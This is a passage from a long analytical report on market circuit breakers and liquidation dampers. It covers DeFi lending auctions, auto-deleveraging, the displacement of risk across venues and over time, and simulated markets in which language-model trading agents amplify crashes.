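The auctions fell more than 5.4 million Dai short of covering the debts. MakerDAO filled most of the gap by creating 20,980 of its governance tokens and selling them for 5.3 million Dai, which diluted the existing holders. Borrowers lost collateral that a working auction would have returned to them. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) puts this loss at up to $2.5 million. Together, the shortfall and the borrowers' loss come to about $7.9 million, close to the estimated value of the ether sold for nothing.

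MakerDAO's *Liquidations 2.0* (2021) reversed the auction so that the price started high and fell until someone bought. In the proposal's example, ether with an oracle price of 1,000 Dai starts at 1,200, and the auction has to restart if the price drops below 720, so nobody can get the collateral for nothing. Buyers could take any part of a lot and settle immediately. They could also use flash loans, so they no longer needed their own Dai.

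The redesign fixed the shortage of bidders, kept a cap on the total debt at auction at once, and added a cap for each type of collateral. But it also let auctions finish almost instantly, and the manual page *Global Liquidation Limit* warns that the overall cap therefore no longer limits the rate of sales. A $10 million cap allows at most $40 million of debt to be auctioned a day if auctions last six hours, but up to $10 million a minute if they last one minute.

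Whether liquidation auctions dampen a fall in prices depends on the cost of taking part. *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi* (Tian and Zhu, 2025) models two opposing effects. Auctions attract more liquidators, so more loans can be liquidated and more collateral reaches the market. But competition also raises the price paid for the collateral, so each loan requires a smaller sale. The second effect is larger when participation costs are low, so auctions dampen the fall, but they can amplify it when costs are high, such as when network congestion raises fees.

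Tian and Zhu found that the price of ether fell by an average of 0.01% around a MakerDAO liquidation and 0.054% around an Aave liquidation. They attribute the difference to MakerDAO's smaller discount, 1.8% on average compared with Aave's 5%. This explanation seems incomplete, because the smaller discount reduces the ether needed to cover a $100,000 debt by only 3%, from about $105,300 to $101,800. Auction winners may also have waited longer before selling, and a comparison of prices within a single block of transactions would miss those later sales.

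### Older prices and extra time

MakerDAO's redesigned auctions set their starting prices from oracle data one to two hours old. This delay makes it harder to trigger liquidations by pushing the price down briefly, and it gives borrowers time to add collateral. According to MakerDAO, late prices in March 2020 helped both borrowers and bidders. But a lender that relies on old prices may act only after the collateral no longer covers the debt.

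Averaging has the same trade-off. Suppose the contract in the example uses the average price over the last 30 minutes, and ether suddenly drops 20%. The average takes 25 minutes to fall 16.7%, so if the price recovers before then, the borrower keeps the ether. If ether instead drops 40% and stays there, the average reaches the trigger after 12.5 minutes. By then the collateral is worth $90,000, so the lenders cannot recover the full $100,000.

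A grace period blocks liquidations for a set time after an outage. If a blockchain stops for two hours while prices fall elsewhere, bots can liquidate loans within seconds of its return, before most people know it is working again. A one-hour grace period would give borrowers time to respond. The contract could still allow liquidation during that hour of loans with a health factor below 0.95, since those are the most likely to leave lenders with a loss.

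Safeguards on prices can also trigger liquidations. Aave limits the reported exchange rate between some linked tokens to prevent manipulation. In March 2026, a timing error set one of these limits too low, which undervalued the collateral by 2.85% and exposed loans with a health factor below about 1.03 to liquidation. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that this triggered almost $27 million of liquidations. Lenders lost nothing, and the firm that ran the safeguard promised to repay borrowers in full, using money recovered from liquidators and Aave's treasury. A month earlier, a pricing error at another lender, Moonwell, had valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12 and left $1.8 million of unpaid debt. A contract could refuse to liquidate when two independent oracles' prices differ by more than, say, 2%, until one of the prices changes or a person checks them.

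### Pauses for thefts and pauses for cascades

Many of DeFi's emergency tools were built to deal with theft. A thief takes assets that the contract should not have released, so stopping withdrawals saves whatever is left. But in a liquidation cascade, the contract is working as designed, and stopping it protects borrowers at the lenders' expense.

The two problems can overlap. *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave's Solvency* (Thompson, 2026) describes an attack on Kelp DAO's bridge, a link between blockchains. After the attack, unbacked tokens reached Aave as collateral. Liquidation works poorly here because few people will pay much for an unbacked token. Blocking new loans against such tokens limits the damage without stopping liquidations of other collateral.

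ERC-7265, a proposed standard from July 2023, would limit how much of each asset can leave a contract in a given period. According to QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks*, the limit is a percentage, and the contract either delays or refuses withdrawals beyond it. With a limit of 20% an hour, a thief could take at most $20 million from a $100 million pool in the first hour. Supporters quoted in The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* expect the standard to let protocols recover most of the money after an attack.

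Anyone with enough capital could also use up the limit on purpose. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, a security audit of such a breaker, warns that this would trap other users' funds until an administrator stepped in. Once the administrator lifted the limit, the attacker could withdraw at the same time as everyone else. In a cascade, the limit could also stop liquidations. A liquidator with a flash loan has to receive and sell the collateral within one transaction, so a delayed withdrawal makes the transaction fail. The designer has to decide in advance whether liquidators are exempt.

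A guardian pause relies on a small group of people, instead of a threshold, to stop some or all of a contract's functions. They hold keys that let them do this without a vote. MakerDAO's redesign gave a similar power to its voters, who could use it without their usual waiting period. They could stop new liquidations while letting people buy from auctions already under way, or, at the strictest setting, stop purchases too. If a pause blocks liquidations but still accepts repayments and extra collateral, borrowers can protect their positions, though lenders still bear the risk that the collateral loses more value. Guardians may also be too slow, since a fast cascade can end before enough of them have signed.

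### Auto-deleveraging

Traders who want more borrowed exposure than a lender like Aave allows usually turn to perpetual futures. These contracts track an asset's price but never expire, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the asset's. A trader might deposit $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall wipes out the deposit, so the exchange tries to close the position after a 9% fall. If the price drops 12% at once, the loss is $1,200, and someone else has to cover the extra $200.

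The exchange's insurance fund covers the loss first. If the fund runs out, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions and uses some of their profits to cover the rest. This can dampen a cascade because the exchange matches losing positions with winning ones instead of having to sell into an empty order book. But some of the winning traders may own bitcoin and have bet on a price fall just to offset the risk of holding it. Once the exchange closes that bet, they may sell the bitcoin, which would push the price down again.

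Most exchanges decide which profitable traders to take money from by ranking them on percentage profit multiplied by leverage and starting at the top. Suppose two similar traders have profits of $100 and $99, and the exchange needs $100. Under this ranking, the exchange can take everything from the first and nothing from the second, while a proportional rule takes about $50 from each. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) shows that, under mild conditions, only the proportional rule passes three tests of fairness. Traders with larger profits must still have larger profits afterwards, multiplying all the amounts by the same factor must not change anyone's share of the loss, and splitting a position between accounts must not reduce what the exchange takes from it.

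*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) chooses which positions to close by minimising the exchange's risk, rather than starting from fairness. The two aims can conflict because the positions that most endanger the exchange may not be the most profitable. Chitra argues that no rule can fully satisfy solvency, fairness and the exchange's long-term revenue at once.

### The liquidations of October 2025

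On 10 and 11 October 2025, a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices used up insurance funds, and several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging. They included Binance, a centralized exchange that holds its customers' assets, and Hyperliquid, a partly decentralized exchange with public trading records. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in about 12 minutes. Its records show 34,983 auto-deleveraging trades that affected 19,337 accounts.

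Chitra estimates that losing traders left a gap of about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from winners than it needed. These figures come from a February 2026 revision, which counts only lost profits. Critics had objected that an earlier version also treated traders' deposits as available. Chitra also suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did, but *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot reconstruct Binance's decisions in the same way because the exchange does not publish the necessary data.

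*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) identifies thin order books as the cause and argues that the danger was visible beforehand. If so, an exchange could have required larger deposits as its order book thinned. But raising deposits for existing positions while prices were falling would have forced more sales.

On-chain lenders seem to have had a much smaller problem in October. The Block reports that Aave's liquidations reached $429 million over six days in early 2026, when ether fell by about 33%, and that this was the highest total since May 2021. Aave's October total must therefore have been lower than $429 million, while Hyperliquid closed nearly five times that amount in 12 minutes.

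Leverage probably explains much of the difference. A trader with ten times leverage may face liquidation after a 9% fall in price. In Chiu and Danisman's sample, the median health factor was 1.44 for borrowers who repeatedly borrowed to buy more collateral and 1.84 for the rest. If the value of their debt stayed constant, the median borrowers in these groups could withstand falls of about 31% and 46% in the value of their collateral. The same shock therefore pushed far fewer loans to the liquidation threshold, regardless of the lender's other dampers.

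Losses also fall on different people in the two systems. Aave had no unpaid debt in 2024, but its borrowers paid liquidation fees of 5% to 10% of the value liquidated in the largest waves. Chiu and Danisman estimate that borrowers' losses rise to between 10% and 30% when missed gains from later recoveries are included. This estimate is high because it assumes borrowers would otherwise have sold at the best price in the following days.

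Winning traders on Hyperliquid covered the losses, and the exchange may have lost business as a result. By the end of November, the value of open positions there was still down by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed the auto-deleveraging, though other causes are possible. Chitra's model of repeated price shocks predicts this kind of cost, because the faster an exchange covers its losses, the more it takes from its biggest winners, who also tend to pay the most in fees.

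## Checking whether risk fell or only moved

Auto-deleveraging on Hyperliquid moved losses to winning traders instead of removing them. Risk is displaced when it moves to another venue, instrument, time or participant instead of falling. An operator who measures risk only where a damper acts can easily mistake displacement for a reduction.

### Five kinds of displacement

| Where the risk goes | Test | Data needed |
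|---|---|---|
| Another venue | Do trading and volatility rise elsewhere as they fall under the rule? | Trades and prices from every venue that offers the same asset |
| Another instrument | Do substitutes with similar payoffs become busier or more volatile? | Prices and volumes for related futures, options, funds and private deals |
| Another time, usually later | Do the missing trades turn up just before or after the rule applies? | Time-stamped orders from well before to well after |
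| Another participant | Do total losses fall, or does someone else bear them? | Profits and losses by owner, across all accounts |
| Rare large losses in place of frequent small ones | Do the worst days get worse while ordinary days improve? | Many years of records, or simulated shocks |

A halt can unintentionally move risk between participants. Moser (1990) points out that stopping one of two linked markets may prevent a trader from using gains in one to offset losses in the other. Suppose a fund has lost $1 million on shares and gained $1 million on futures. If the futures market stops before the fund collects its gain, it may have to sell shares to raise cash.

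Risk is hardest to detect when it moves from frequent small losses to rare large ones. Suppose a damper prevents 20 losses a year of $1 million each but creates a 10% chance each year of losing $200 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year either way, but on average nine annual reviews in ten will show no losses. An operator would need about 29 years of records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one large loss.

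### Subrahmanyam's two markets

Risk can also move to an earlier time. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed how prices can vary more when traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which is called the magnet effect. Suppose a fund plans to sell 10,000 shares now and 10,000 in an hour, and each sale would lower the price by 1%. If the fund fears a halt, it sells all 20,000 now. The price drops 2% at once, which brings the halt closer.

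The model then adds a smaller "satellite" market beside the main one, with a halt that stops both. As traders switch to the satellite, volatility and liquidity fall on the main market and rise on the satellite. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review published by the UK government, links this kind of switch to triggers that depend on price moves in only one market. Stopping linked markets together may therefore not be enough if the trigger depends on prices in only one of them. The main market would look calmer and halt less often, so its operator would probably consider the rule a success.

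### A venue that improves by 37.5% and a system that improves by 11%

Suppose a new rule takes effect on one venue, and volatility there falls from 4 to 2.5, an improvement of 37.5%. On a second venue, without the rule, volatility rises from 1 to 3. The first venue's share of trading drops from 70% to 50%. Weighting each venue by its share gives

before: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1

after: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.75.

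The total improves by only 11%, and even that figure depends on the weights. It improves by 14.5% with the old trading shares throughout, but worsens by 10% with the new ones throughout. The average also doesn't show who gained and who lost. If traders moved only from the first venue to the second, the groups are as follows.

| Traders | Share of trading | Volatility before | Volatility after |
|---|---|---|---|
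| Stayed on the first venue | 50% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Moved to the second venue | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| Used the second venue all along | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The 30% who never used the first venue now face three times as much volatility because of a rule that did not apply to them.

An average of volatilities also doesn't show whether bad moves happen at the same time. If the venues' price moves were unrelated before the rule and perfectly correlated afterwards, the volatility of a portfolio split between them in proportion to trading would fall from 2.82 to 2.75, or about 2%.

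### Sweden's transaction tax

Sweden taxed share trades from January 1984. In July 1986 it doubled the rate to 1% each for buyer and seller, or 2% per trade. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied 1980 to 1987 and found that volatility did not decline, although share prices and turnover did. The large shift of trading to London came with the 1986 increase.

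Sweden's tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid it by using brokers elsewhere. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) compares Stockholm's share of trading in large Swedish companies with the shares of London and New York. Stockholm's share averaged 61% in 1988, 52% in 1991, and 56% in 1992, after Sweden had abolished the tax. For the telecoms company Ericsson, it was only 27% in 1988 but recovered to 41% by 1992. The figures start four years after the tax was introduced, so they cannot show how much trading left at first.

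Avoidance of Sweden's tax on share trading took years to develop. A group of large US institutions paid an average tax of 1.36% per round trip (a purchase and a sale) in Swedish shares in 1987, and 0.26% in 1990, although the official rate was 2% throughout. A review in the first year would have missed most of this avoidance. Swedish investors had fewer ways to avoid the tax, because moving money abroad cost them three times the round-trip tax. Campbell and Froot suggest that they tended to trade less instead of trading elsewhere.

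In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to debt, at no more than 0.015% for each side. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* reports that annual turnover in the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor to 532 billion. Campbell and Froot found that investors had switched to untaxed local substitutes, so trading was displaced to other instruments.

Barr and Sellin tested whether the tax changed share volatility, using data up to 1995, and found no significant effect in either direction. Their first estimates, from daily prices, suggested that the tax raised volatility, but that result disappeared when they used a statistical model that allowed for more extreme days. The tax clearly moved trading, but nobody has shown that it reduced risk.

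### Amaranth's gas positions

The hedge fund Amaranth moved its risk to a later contract and then to another exchange within days. *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces these moves through the records of the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) and the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). ICE had no position limits at the time.

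On 8 August 2006, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its short position in September gas, which was about 45% of all September futures outstanding on the exchange. Between 7 and 9 August, the fund cut that position from 53,979 contracts to 24,290. Over the same period, it increased its short position in October gas from 47,995 contracts to 73,210, offsetting about 85% of the September reduction.

NYMEX objected to the October position too. Amaranth then reduced its holdings on NYMEX and increased them in the matching ICE contracts, which traders used for the same purposes. By 11 August, Amaranth held 29% of NYMEX's September contracts, which NYMEX described as comfortable. NYMEX had no routine access to ICE's records. On 21 August, Amaranth was short 56,423 September contracts across the two exchanges, and by 29 August it was short 104,707, mostly on ICE. At that size, each one-cent price move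 changed the fund's profit or loss by more than $10 million.

Amaranth's gas positions lost over $2 billion between late August and mid-September, and the $8 billion fund had to liquidate its portfolio. The Subcommittee blames the fund's trades for several large price jumps that year, but concedes that nobody can say exactly how much Amaranth's selling contributed to the late-August price fall, because gas for immediate use was also getting cheaper. The gap between exchanges was not the only weakness, since NYMEX had repeatedly raised the fund's accountability levels earlier in the year. But a combined total for both exchanges would have shown at once that the August orders had not worked.

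### Fund prices on 24 August 2015

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but it becomes unreliable when trading in either has stopped. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-mini futures had fallen to their 5% limit before the opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 single-security halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded funds and similar products.

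By 9:35 a.m., the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to the SEC summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The official index used Friday's closing prices for the shares that had not opened, so it never fell more than 5.2%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the index, was down 7.8% at its lowest. The market-wide circuit breaker therefore did not trigger.

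SPY, VOO and IVV are all funds that track the S&P 500. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, with spreads about six times their usual width. IVV was halted twice and had extreme price deviations. Between the halts, its spread reached more than 250 times the average.

The halts probably did not start the trouble, since a halt begins only after the price has moved. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that funds with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. A fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also very volatile, even though all those shares had opened on time.

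The evidence on options is also mixed. Options on halted funds went longer without firm quotes, even after the analysts allowed for the halts themselves. But when options on IVV were trading, their spreads were similar to those of options on SPY and VOO. Spreads on SPY options widened from 33 cents to $4.22 although SPY never halted, so halts cannot explain all of the disruption.

### China's A- and B-shares

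Chinese companies can issue A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed spillovers between the two markets around the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016. The researchers conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery, and added to volatility and speculation. Two halt days in one week are weak evidence, because the news that drove A-shares down could have affected B-shares without any spillover from the halts.

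### Cases without migration

Britain also taxes share trades, but it taxes the legal transfer of ownership, wherever the trade takes place. Campbell and Froot conclude that investors cannot avoid the British tax by trading abroad. But the tax encourages them to use untaxed substitutes, and it seems to reduce trading somewhat. In later work on transaction taxes, Coelho found that moving trades across borders no longer seems to be the typical response, because traders have more ways to avoid the tax. High-frequency trading on regulated exchanges responded most strongly.

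A damper can reduce activity without moving it, as two cases from earlier sections show. When the main exchange halted a share, trading in it also dwindled on other European venues, and Italy's message fee thinned order books even when other venues were counted. The fall in activity may itself be harmful, though. Even if trades have not moved to another country, the evaluator still has to check whether they moved to other instruments.

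### How spillovers distort a comparison

Researchers often estimate a rule's effect by subtracting the change in untreated assets from the change in treated ones. This works if the rule leaves the untreated assets alone. In the two-venue example, volatility changed by −1.5 on the treated venue and by +2 on the other, so the estimate is

−1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

The rule appears to have removed 3.5 of the original 4 points of volatility because the calculation counts the harm to the second venue as a benefit to the first. A calming spillover causes the opposite error. If volatility on the second venue had dropped from 1 to 0.5, the estimate would be −1, which would understate the improvement.

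Displaced trades are most likely to go to the most similar asset, which also usually seems the best comparison. *The effects of stamp duty on the level and volatility of equity prices* (1997), from the Bank of England, compares London shares with American receipts for the same shares. The two differ only in how stamp duty applies to them, which rules out most other explanations for a difference in price. To compare volatility, however, a researcher would also have to check whether the tax had pushed trading into the receipts.

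A third group solves much of this problem. Suppose volatility in a distant market, with different traders and assets, rose from 2 to 2.2 because of general news. Measured against that market, the rule lowered volatility by 1.7 on the first venue and raised it by 1.8 on the second. At the original trading shares, the net effect is

0.7 × (−1.7) + 0.3 × 1.8 = −0.65.

### An evaluation plan

The operator should fix the system boundary before collecting results, or it will be tempting to leave out the places that got worse. The boundary should include every venue and instrument that gives nearly the same payoff. An easy way to find these is to ask traders where they would go if the rule blocked them. The operator also has to choose the weights and link each owner's accounts across venues.

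The comparison group should be exposed to the same general news as the covered assets but not share their traders. It helps to phase the rule in across groups of linked assets, in random order, because if the rule covers one share but not a close substitute, the substitute will absorb displaced trades. To measure displacement directly, the operator can cover a quarter of the assets in some groups and three quarters in others. If uncovered assets become more volatile where more of the other assets in their group are covered, risk is probably moving. Some of this displacement may end once the rule covers every asset, so the operator should keep measuring after the last stage, and for years if avoidance develops as slowly as it did in Sweden.

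The results should include the tail as well as the average, for example the mean loss on the worst 1% of days. A year of 250 trading days has only two or three such days. Adding more assets helps less than it seems to, because their worst days tend to coincide. Simulated shocks can partly make up for the shortage of data.

Halts also hide the size of price moves. If a share is falling from 100 to 80 and trading stops at 90, the records show a fall of 10 until trading resumes. For this reason, Gerig and Murphy counted pauses instead of measuring price changes. An evaluator can also use the reopening price and the prices of substitutes that kept trading.

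Finally, the operator should decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw the rule. For example, it might do so if the weighted total improves by less than 5%, or if losses on the worst days rise anywhere inside the boundary by more than they fall where the rule applies.

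## Testing dampers on simulated markets of language-model agents

In a simulated market, an operator can run the same shock with and without a damper and change nothing else, whereas a real crash cannot be replayed without its halt. But the result is only as reliable as the simulated traders are realistic, and researchers often have to invent their behaviour. In the preprint *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) instead measured how three language models respond to market conditions and based the behaviour of hundreds of simulated agents on those responses.

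### From measured decisions to a market

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each managed 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold in 108 situations, with three attempts at each. The situations varied by recent price change (nine values), position (just bought, or 3% down), company (three) and whether there was a false headline.

With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

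The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. It has up to 800 agents, each with 300 shares. The agents decide at staggered times, each once every 240 seconds, which is roughly as long as one published trading system takes to decide. Each agent buys or sells with the measured probabilities, and a selling agent sells all its shares in one order. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, and this impact can grow fivefold as volatility rises.

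Three shocks start at minute ten. The false headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by 2.6%. An outside crash modelled on the 2010 crash, with 220,000 shares sold over five minutes, lowers it by 9.2%.

These depths follow from how many shares the value traders buy at a given discount. The outside seller sells 733 shares a second, and the price settles where the value traders buy that many, at a discount of 733/80 = $9.17. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each within 240 seconds, they sell 500 a second, which implies a discount of $6.25. The actual fall after the headline was larger, at 9.6%, probably because some of the 300-share orders arrived close together while liquidity was thin.

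### What the dampers did

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Each entry in the table is the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Rule | False headline | 120,000-share sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
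| Agents, no rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and position cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price band | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually far within a minute. It doesn't call a language model, so it doesn't have to wait four minutes for a decision. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and the cap limits each agent to 300 shares. Both rules return the crash caused by the outside seller to 9.2%. They cannot reduce it further because they don't restrain that seller.

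The loss limit works less well after the headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crash. Requiring a second source stops the agents from reacting to false news but does nothing when they are reacting to prices.

The action triggered at the 3% limit matters more than the number itself. When Wang and Saxena made the limit sell an agent's shares instead of stopping its trading, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their triggers, as stop-loss orders do in real markets. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, and selling them all at once would lower the price by $48 even at the lowest price impact. In the outside crash, all 150 runs collapsed even with the order freeze added, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

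### Why the price band did not respond

The simulated exchange uses the US limit up-limit down rule, which restricts trading to a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, set here at 5% either side. The headline triggered no trading pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price slides steadily from $100 to $92 over those four minutes. The five-minute average then covers one minute at $100 and four minutes averaging $96, which makes it $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price is still inside the band after falling 8%. If the band were fixed around the starting price, its lower edge would be $95, and the price would have crossed it.

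The outside crash triggered about two pauses per run, probably because its selling was faster, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the crash to 12.9%.

### False halts in calm hours

The order freeze responds much sooner than the price band but also halts agents when nothing is wrong. Its threshold is three times the normal standard deviation of one-minute price changes, which is at most about 23 cents with random noise of one cent a second. One agent's 300-share order moves the price by 12 cents, so two such orders close together can trigger a freeze.

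In an hour without any shock, the rule froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents were frozen for about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the averages to 0.2 freezes for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss limit and position cap also in place, the rule at this higher threshold still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the depth it reached without agents.

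The freeze could also harm investors by trapping them when bad news was true. Wang and Saxena tested this with an 8% drop in the share's real value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This result depends on value traders who know the new value and keep buying.

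### Changing the agents and the market

Wang and Saxena then changed one setting at a time, again with 400 DeepSeek agents unless the table gives a different mix.

| Setting | Headline runs that crash | Depth of outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 13% | 13.3% |
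| Three models mixed | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personas | 100% | 14.1% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 31.6% (18.4% without agents) |

Faster decisions make the crash worse because the agents sell again before value traders have absorbed the last round. The loop is reinforcing, so delay helps. Spreading out the decision cycles gives value traders more time, but this protects the market less as agents are added, and 600 agents on varied cycles crash it in 97% of headline runs. Splitting each sale into four orders has a similar limit, preventing every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

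Mixing the models makes the outside crash shallower because a third of the agents use Luna, which doesn't react to falling prices. It doesn't help after the headline, which makes all three models sell. Giving agents personas, such as a retiree or a day trader, also has mixed results. Buy-and-hold and value investors keep their shares after the headline, so only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents crash. But the momentum persona makes Luna agents sell when prices fall. In runs with 400 Luna agents, the 120,000-share sale always becomes a flash crash if the agents have personas and never does if they don't.

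Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found evidence that mixing models may help only partly. They compared the trading decisions of seven models after removing each model's response to mispricing. The remaining variation was correlated between models, more strongly between more capable ones. Averaging across any number of such models could only halve the variance, from 0.021 to 0.010, making them equivalent to at most about two independent traders. In their simulated market, agents with accurate information kept the price closer to its true value. When all the agents read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

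### How far the results reach

Wang and Saxena's simulated market is thin, and deeper markets take more agents to crash. When the market was five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash every headline run. The simulated value traders also never run out of money or panic, whereas buyers almost disappeared in the Flash Crash. The simulation has only one asset and one trading venue, so it cannot show whether the freeze would move selling to other assets or venues.

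The most important limitation for judging the freeze is that the agents do not learn. They follow a fixed table of probabilities, so they cannot anticipate a freeze and sell early, which is how the magnet effect would arise. In a partial check, Luna made 10,003 live decisions at prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table. This supports using the table for the headline shock, but the check did not involve agents anticipating a freeze. The materials Wang and Saxena list for release do not include the market simulator, so other researchers would have to rebuild it to test this.

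The large effects are still informative. The effects of a stop-loss that sells and a loss limit that stops trading differ so much that modest errors in the model are unlikely to reverse their ranking. The exact falls and crash rates are much less reliable.

### A comparison of halts and price limits

An older simulation, in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023), shows more generally when a moving price band fails. In it, 1,000 simple rule-based agents traded a share worth 10,000. For a period, 15% of orders turned into mistaken sales, and the falling price set off stop-loss orders. Mizuta and Yagi compared a trading halt with a price limit, which moves any order priced outside a band to the edge of that band. They ran each of 35 combinations of band width and reference period 100 times, using the same random numbers for every rule.

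The halt and the price limit work only if the band moves more slowly than the price would fall on its own, which was about 0.052 per time step. A band 100 wide, measured from the price 10,000 steps earlier, can move by 0.01 per step. With this band, the price fell by 315 under either rule, compared with 2,054 under bands too wide to take effect. A band 200 wide, measured from the price 1,000 steps earlier, can move by 0.2 per step. With this band, the halt barely reduced the fall, to 1,954, and the price limit increased it slightly, to 2,194. The same comparison applies to the US band, which is measured from a five-minute average. That average lags a steady fall by about two and a half minutes, so a 5% band allows the price to fall by roughly 2% a minute without a pause.

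The price limit did worse than the halt when the limit's reference period was shorter than the life of an order. Sell orders piled up at the edge of the band, the band moved down, and more piled up at the new edge. These old orders then blocked the recovery. With a band 20 wide and a reference 2,000 steps old, the price fell by 302 under the limit and 207 under the halt. Cancelling orders outside the band, instead of moving them to the edge, cut the difference from 95 to 3. A platform that blocks an agent's action should probably reject the action instead of saving it for later.

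The simulation favours halts in one respect. The period of mistaken orders keeps running while trading is stopped, so some of those orders never reach the market. Mizuta and Yagi caution that their results apply to mistaken orders in a single share and don't account for traders who rush to sell before a halt.

### Other tests with language models

A damper can also act inside the model. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran auctions among LLM agents for a share with a constant value of 14. Prompts that discouraged particular trading biases made price bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. The weakness of this damper is that an agent's owner can remove the calming prompt. An order freeze outside the model doesn't depend on that prompt.

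*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made the language model the market operator and used rule-based traders. The model had to choose between forcing a borrower to sell before a shock and placing a large standing offer to buy. Across 24 simulated markets, letting one model experiment in a practice market first cut its average loss from choosing the worse option by 57%. The better damper thus depended on the market, and testing helped to identify it. But the practice and final markets came from the same simulator, so the result does not show that the choice would carry over to a real exchange.

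*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reducing leverage would lower the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. This is weak support for a borrowing cap, because the estimate comes from a statistical model of finished runs and the market was not run again under a cap. The leverage measure is also based on the speed and acceleration of the price instead of traders' debts.

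*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market. Using these experiments to generate hypotheses seems right, since they can eliminate bad rules without the expense of a live trial and suggest which others deserve one.

### A test protocol

1. Measure how the agents decide in the states that a crash would create, including large losses and misleading news. Write down the pass mark before running anything, for example that agents may deepen no shock by more than one percentage point.

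2. Run the market without agents, then with agents and no damper, using paired seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers, so two runs with the same seed have the same noise and the same shock. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs.

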